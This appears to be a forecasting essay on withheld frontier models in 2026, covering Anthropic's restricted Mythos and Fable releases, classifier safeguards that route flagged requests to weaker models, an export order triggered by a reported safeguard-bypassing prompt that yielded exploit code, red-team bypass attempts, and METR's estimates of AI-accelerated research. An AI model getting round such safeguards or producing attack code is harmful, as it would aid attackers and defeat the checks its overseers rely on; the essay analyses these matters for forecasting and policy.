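OpenAI rejected the request to stop, saying it needs to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to build better tools. AGMAI is concerned about human understanding of mathematics, and it has good reason to worry when a company solves problems faster than anyone can read the answers. But a halt would deprive forecasters of some of the clearest public evidence of what unreleased models can do. Giving researchers earlier access would serve both AGMAI and forecasters better than a halt.

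Other mathematicians are adapting to a supply of results they don't control. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October and recommended that departments change how they hire and evaluate research, and that subject experts build shared libraries of formal proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for lasting partnerships with AI companies, provided the mathematical community guides them.

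Forecasters have turned to lists of problems fixed in advance, where a model's failures count as well as its successes. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. The benchmark works well for public models, which Epoch AI can run itself, but a company with an unreleased model could try the problems privately and announce the result only if it was good. To prevent that, the company would have to tell an outside body before each run which model it was using and how much computing it would allow, and agree to publish the score whatever it was.

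## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: restricted access, safeguards and a government order

Companies like to show what an unreleased model can do in mathematics, but they have more reason to withhold a model whose abilities could help criminals. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam, so it published only a small version with less than a tenth as many weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and concluded that the delay had given researchers time to study the risks, while critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The lack of such evidence couldn't settle the argument, because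 either a harmless model or a successful delay could explain it.

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld its Mythos and Fable models in three different ways in just over four months. It first limited a whole model to selected partners, then sold a successor with some abilities blocked, and then a government order forced it to switch that successor off.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the newest model |
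|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff | Employees |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Employees and selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone, with strong safeguards; partners, with fewer |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations | Those organisations |
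| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after the government lifts the controls | Anyone, with stricter safeguards than before |

### Mythos Preview: selected partners only

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before opening it to widespread internal use. Anthropic had never held such a review before, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. Anthropic acknowledges that internal use later exposed problems in its safety processes.

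In tests without human guidance, Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and published a system card of more than 200 pages, but did not put the model on sale. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. Partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that Anthropic also committed $100 million to help partners strengthen their systems.

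Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling catastrophic risks, did not require it to restrict access. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy. Under the policy, Anthropic had judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this. A forecaster who had read the policy closely would therefore have expected Anthropic to sell the model as usual. The policy also might not stop the company from releasing a similar model later.

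The concern was mainly about hacking, but Anthropic withheld the whole model, including its gains in programming, office work and scientific research. Even the partners could use it only for security, so they had little chance to learn how well it would do legal or accounting work. For most of these other abilities, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own test results.

Anthropic let several outside groups, including government bodies, test the model more widely for dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation, and for signs that people could lose control of it. Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist separately assessed the model's welfare. METR measured the model's time horizon, and the result became public in May.

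The UK AI Security Institute has the most informative outside results on hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the institute's comparison of Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview at breaking into simulated computer networks. Each model completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had managed. The institute judged that both models could attack small company networks with weak security once inside.

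The simulations had no human defenders, so they don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded bank's systems. They are still good evidence that Anthropic was restricting a real ability. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, both models did better than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, according to Axios. It went ahead with a public release nine weeks later. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

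Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. The extra safeguards cover hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on building frontier AI systems.

Anthropic checks for hacking in two steps. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the detector finds anything suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notify the user. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default when a request is blocked, but can have blocked requests sent to a weaker model instead.

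Anthropic set the system to block many requests that are probably harmless. This makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, but a programmer fixing an ordinary bug may end up with the weaker model.

The safeguard against building AI systems originally altered the model's capabilities while the model was running. Two days after the launch, Anthropic switched to sending the requests it covered to a weaker model. The change makes outside testing easier because a tester can count refusals and notices, but could easily mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

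It is hard to give a single figure for how often requests reach the weaker model. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*, a summary of the launch post, reports that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no switch to that model. But the safeguards intervened in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and in 407 of 410 trials in a test of writing attacks on the Chrome browser.

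The rate of intervention also depends on whether it is measured by run or by turn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which came out on 1 September, describes a test in which several copies of the model rebuilt programs together. The weaker model took at least one turn in 72% of the runs but fewer than 1% of all turns, and a headline could give either figure as the rate.

### What a blocked request does to a score

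Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 unless its safeguards are triggered, which moves its score towards that of Opus 4.8.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Firefox 147 (writing working attacks) | 88.4% | Close to Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |

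Anthropic did not publish hacking scores for Fable 5. The model's safeguards intervened on every hacking test, so the company concluded that Fable 5 would do about as well as Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only the public product would therefore rarely see it turn a Firefox flaw into a working attack, although the same weights can do so nearly nine times in ten.

The Terminal-Bench result can be used to estimate how much switching to Opus 4.8 lowers performance. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on trials where the safeguards did not intervene, the entire 3.7-point loss came from the 20.9% of trials that Opus 4.8 finished. The success rate on those trials would then have been about 18 percentage points lower than Mythos 5's (3.7 / 0.209).

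If no weaker model had taken over the blocked trials and each had counted as a failure, Fable 5 would have scored about 70% (88.0 × 0.791), well below Opus 4.8. This assumes the blocked trials were no harder than the rest. The same weights could thus score 88%, 84% or 70%, depending on the safeguards and on how the tester treats a refusal.

Anthropic's later tests used two scoring rules for tasks that triggered the safeguards. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder test of computer use, Fable 5.1 got zero for those tasks. On most other benchmarks, a weaker model took them over. Differences in Fable 5.1's results across benchmarks therefore reflect different scoring rules as well as different skills.

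Safeguards can also distort comparisons between models. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and data tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and the older Mythos 5 scored 79.3%, but Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards and Mythos 5 without them. The safeguards ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and Anthropic counted these as failures. If all four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, so the safeguards may explain most of the difference.

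Version 5.1 also had the clearest gap between the public and restricted models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap comes from tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", and points out that none of these tasks is meant to involve hacking. The gap is only about twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible.

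According to the same blog post, users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group reran its tests and traced the difference to the safeguards, which were passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The model's weights had not changed. A company can therefore raise or lower the public frontier by adjusting a filter, without training a new model.

By November the scores were even easier to misread. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released that month, includes two hacking results and one protein-design result from Mythos 5.2 in the "Fable 5.2" column of its benchmark table. The table labels them, but a hurried reader could still mistake Mythos 5.2's 76.3% on the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench for Fable 5.2's score. The page gives both models' scores for one scientific benchmark, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos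 5.2.

A forecaster should treat a score as a result of both the model and its safeguards. If a question in August had asked whether Anthropic's next model would reach 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the answer would have been Yes if it counted any model that existed, because of Mythos 5.1, but No if it counted only what the public could use, even though the weights were the same. A well-written question would specify which version counts, and whether a refusal counts as a failure or the tester may use another model's answer instead.

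Safeguards also affect safety scores. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse with its safeguards on, because the weaker models that answered blocked requests were less well aligned. In one set of tests that paddo describes, attackers tried to hijack the model while it was programming, and every successful attack came through an answer from a weaker model. The attackers were sending requests that the safeguards should block, so ordinary customers would see this far less often.

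### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, according to The Edge Singapore. The letter required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) adds that the order covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, so it limited internal use as well as sales.

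Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, even though the order did not forbid Americans from using them. It did so because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

American export rules allow the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and they can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Both provisions fit what happened here. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, which makes them an awkward way to deal with unsafe software, because an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI and advised AI companies to consider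 how they would check their users' nationality.

The government acted on national security grounds after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. When prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It tested several, including older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed the strongest public model from the market over something customers could already do with weaker ones.

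Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported. On 12 June, officials could not rule out that the same approach would expose more dangerous abilities. They also had some reason to doubt the safeguards. Before the launch, testers from the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past them for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a whole one. But about 100,000 attempts in a public contest had produced no general way around very similar safeguards. This evidence could justify a pause of a few days to investigate, but it is a weaker case for the two and a half weeks that followed.

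Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to share information about serious failures quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

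The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its findings support lifting the controls better than imposing them.

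The government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

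Anthropic and several Glasswing partners also began drafting a scale for rating safeguard failures, to give companies and officials a shared standard for when to act. It would measure how far a failure takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The failure in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure, by Anthropic's account, because weaker models could do the same work. The scale is a sensible idea, but someone outside the company should also rate its failures.

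For forecasters, the episode shows that general release can be temporary. A question on whether a Mythos-class model would go on general sale by 20 June would have resolved Yes, even though none was on general sale on that date.

### Time to repair software

The main argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders needed a head start. The same model can help a software company find and fix a flaw or help a criminal exploit it. If the company gets the model first, it can repair the flaw before most attackers know where to look. Defenders therefore had a specific task during this delay, unlike during the delayed release of GPT-2.

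The length of the head start matters because, after a flaw is found, developers need time to repair it and customers need time to install the repair. Suppose a software company needs a month to write and test a repair, and its customers take another two months to install it. The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would be enough to write the repair, but not for all customers to install it.

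In practice defenders had longer, because Fable 5 went on sale with its hacking abilities blocked. On 1 September, almost five months after the April announcement, Anthropic began letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches customers, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The model's more dangerous hacking abilities were still restricted, so a single release lag for the whole model would hide the differences between abilities.

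A head start can also end early if a rival releases a model with similar abilities or someone gains access without permission. In April, reports emerged that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos Preview. Anthropic also thought that a skilled and well-funded government could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, which restricting sales does not prevent.

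The best direct evidence for the argument would be the number of serious flaws that Glasswing partners found, and the share they had repaired before others could find them. Firefox is a useful example of how the process can work, although it began with an older model. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in version 147 of the browser, and Mozilla, its developer, had repaired them by version 148. Anthropic later used the old version to test how well newer models could turn those flaws into attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. (The test left out some of the browser's normal defences.)

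The repairs removed flaws that a weaker model could find but rarely exploit, before a much stronger model could exploit them. This supports giving defenders early access, but it does not show how much Glasswing itself achieved. The amount of money committed or the number of partners enrolled would be a poor substitute for a count of repairs.

### Objections to restricted access

Restricted access gives the chosen organisations an advantage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could use Mythos Preview to protect their products while a small software firm had to wait. When the government first allowed access to Mythos 5 again, only American organisations got it. In September, Anthropic's programme to give life scientists fuller access was also open only to American organisations, according to paddo.

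Supporters can reply that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to the model. This argument is strong for operating systems and browsers, but weaker for a small hospital that runs outdated programs and reuses passwords. The UK AI Security Institute built its simulated networks around these weaknesses. A repair at Microsoft does not remove them, so such organisations need help with their own systems.

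Anthropic widened access in September, when it began selling Claude Security to large customers. The product uses Mythos 5.1 to search their code for flaws and suggest repairs. Customers see what the model finds but cannot give it other instructions. This is a good compromise because it spreads much of the defensive benefit without giving customers a general hacking tool.

Another objection is that a company gains publicity by calling its own product too dangerous to sell. *Behold Mythos!* describes months of headlines that "teased" a model with extraordinary abilities before Anthropic released Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release. Releasing it so soon afterward could make the original warning look like marketing.

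Anthropic's June release does not show that the warning was false, because the released product lacked most of the abilities that had worried the company in April. The UK institute's results also suggest that the danger was real. Publicity may still have been part of the motive, since a company can benefit from a true warning. Outside tests are the best way to tell a real danger from publicity, and they are more useful when the testers publish their own findings.

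Just Security raises the more serious objection that governments depended on one company's goodwill. No regulator had the authority to require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Another developer might have sold a similar model immediately or published its weights, which nobody can take back.

The export order two months later showed that the American government had more power than this suggests. But the order was a poor substitute for a safety law. The government announced no standard in advance, and the order took the models away from defenders as well as attackers. Within three days, cybersecurity experts were publicly urging the government to lift the order, according to Poireault. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, with a lasting and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

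After the settlement, the government still depended on Anthropic to share models and information. The company's promises to do so were largely voluntary, and other developers had not made all the same promises. CAISI's tests were valuable because they gave officials their own evidence, but CAISI relied on developers to invite it and might not see the model it most needed to test.

Just Security proposes a law that would let regulators test a powerful model before general release and pause the release if the risks were unacceptable. It compares this to bank stress tests. The proposal would be fairer and more predictable than a private letter if the law set clear limits on when regulators could act. But regulators could act only when a developer wanted to make a model widely available, so the law would not have covered the six weeks in which Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before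 the company announced it.

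## Evidence from inside Anthropic on how much AI speeds up AI research

During the weeks when only Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, they could use it to help build its successors. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research changes the next model before the public has seen either one. The best evidence of the size of this effect is in company records, so the company controls that evidence too.

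Suppose a company takes eight months to develop each new model and then holds it back for four months before release. Customers get each model four months before the next one is finished. If staff use a new model to halve the development time of its successor, the successor is finished on the day the first model is released.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor unaided. The code figure doesn't show how much faster research is going, because research may not speed up in proportion to code output.

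### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use.

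Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Changing release lags misled the AI 2027 forecasters, and dating every model this way would avoid that distortion.

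| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in nearly two. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate almost anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models.

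METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. The public figures alone support an estimate between 1.4 and 1.9, so a reader who accepts 2 is relying partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

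The unreleased models affect both the shape of the trend and its slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and kept the same pace before and after. The newer internal models make that view harder to believe and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Forecasters who expected a single jump would predict much slower progress in 2027 than those who expected the faster pace to last, and in October 2026 only insiders could compare the two predictions with the latest scores.

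All of these figures concern "well-specified tasks", where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized them with the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

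### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

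Most of the speedup seems to come from AI helping people, since AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Staff also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon contribute more independently.

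Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasts, but outsiders can hardly check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

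Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

His defence is plausible for details of training methods, which a rival could copy. It is also a safety argument of a kind, because helping rivals go faster would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the defence weakens with time, because a year later a forecast of a model's scores would be of little use to a rival, while outsiders could still use it to check how well Anthropic had predicted its own progress.

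Publishing the redacted evidence would not have resolved all the uncertainty. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. The METR team was not unanimous about its main conclusion either.

### The August report and the policy threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions that must be met for AI to count as having dramatically accelerated research under the version of Anthropic's scaling policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, AI's contribution must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

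In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. The model was above the previous trend, but the company attributed the gain to factors other than AI. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic's August risk report had public and private versions. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

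METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but it would have led readers to think it unlikely that research had already doubled in speed. Had they read the private version, they would have put the chance not far below one half. This omission is serious because the threshold is supposed to give early warning.

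| 2026 | Statement on how much faster progress had become |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: above trend, but not because of AI |
| August, public | Anthropic: significantly faster, but by less than 2 |
| August, private | Anthropic: just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5: at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
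| 5 November | METR: about 2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic: threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

The last statement appeared in an amended filing for the company's stock-market listing. Anthropic said it relied on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of its current models. The policy allows this because it is enough to "expect" the speedup. This rule is sensible for safety because precautions can start before research speeds up. But forecasters should not treat the filing as confirmation that the current models had already doubled the pace.

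Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, and METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Measured against a faster baseline, an apparent doubling could be closer to a 1.4-fold increase.

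### Forecasting the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project uses a different kind of internal evidence to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters start from uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast.

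An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so AI's contribution is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* assumes that this contribution grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

| Present uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Doublings needed to reach an uplift of 20 | Months remaining |
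|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | log₂(19 / 3) = 2.7 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | log₂(19 / 0.2) = 6.6 | 33 |

The first row uses Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates from August 2026, which put the Automated Coder around May 2028. The second row takes Anthropic's staff surveys at face value. The survey is from April 2026, so nine months later would be January 2027. The third row starts from the top of the range METR found in an experiment with developers.

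Kokotajlo set present uplift at 2 as a compromise between several sources. Anthropic's April survey had a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which would probably mean somewhat more for coding alone. Kokotajlo treated METR's lowest result, 1.04, as roughly a lower bound.

The doubling time also comes from the surveys. Reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the surveys covered a period of unusually fast progress. He then settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

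The target of 20 is also his judgement. The group's full model gives 32, but it doesn't account for the possibility that AI can finish coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Using 32 would add less than four months to the first forecast, so that forecast depends less on the target than on the present uplift and the doubling time.

METR's November assessment sharply changed the group's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI accounting for 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to replace a company's human researchers as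 well as its coders, would arrive before 2029. After the assessment, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

This is a large change to base on one uncertain estimate. The same calculation would give an AI contribution of only 1.2 if Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 times the old one, which would not have surprised METR, and 2.4 if it were 3 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

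### What staff report and what experiments find

Employees can easily notice when AI helps them, but they are much less able to say how long the work would have taken without it. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR also found, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so readers could see only a summary of the survey.

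The results also depend on who is surveyed and whether the mean or the median is reported. In a forum post, wunan notes that an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, for Claude Opus 4.5, had a median uplift of 2 but a mean above 3. A few very high estimates can produce such a gap.

Employees may also understand the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which an uplift of 4 means the company would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. But an engineer who finishes one program in a quarter of the usual time could honestly report an uplift of 4 without using the strict definition.

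The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall uplift. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5 / 10), an uplift of only about 1.8x.

METR has tested how well developers judge their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, it randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In a later experiment, METR found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. It suspected this was too low, because people who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to join a study that might forbid it.

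Neither experiment measures what Anthropic's staff can do with its best internal models in late 2026. The 2025 trial used much weaker AI, and its participants worked on software they already knew very well. The trial is still useful as evidence about self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

Surveys can still be useful for measuring growth. If staff always overstate AI's contribution threefold, reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4 would mean true uplifts of about 1.08 and 2, but AI's contribution would have the same doubling time in both series. Kokotajlo could therefore reject the survey's level and keep much of its trend, although this method fails if growing enthusiasm leads staff to overstate more with each new model.

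In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, employees reported a speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. If the April survey and the October polls were comparable, the speed-up minus 1 would have risen from 3 to 11 in six months, doubling every 3.2 months, which is close to Kokotajlo's corrected survey trend. But the polls asked about people's own work in general, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

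Another approach is to infer uplift from engineers' output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If researchers had spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code had required a fixed amount of that work, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. According to METR's summary of his argument, the eightfold rise implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone under more usual economic assumptions. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The extra code may also be worth less, for example if teams now build prototypes of many ideas they would once have rejected after a short discussion.

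### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the pace of progress to uplift. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute more than compute, the factor is smaller, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

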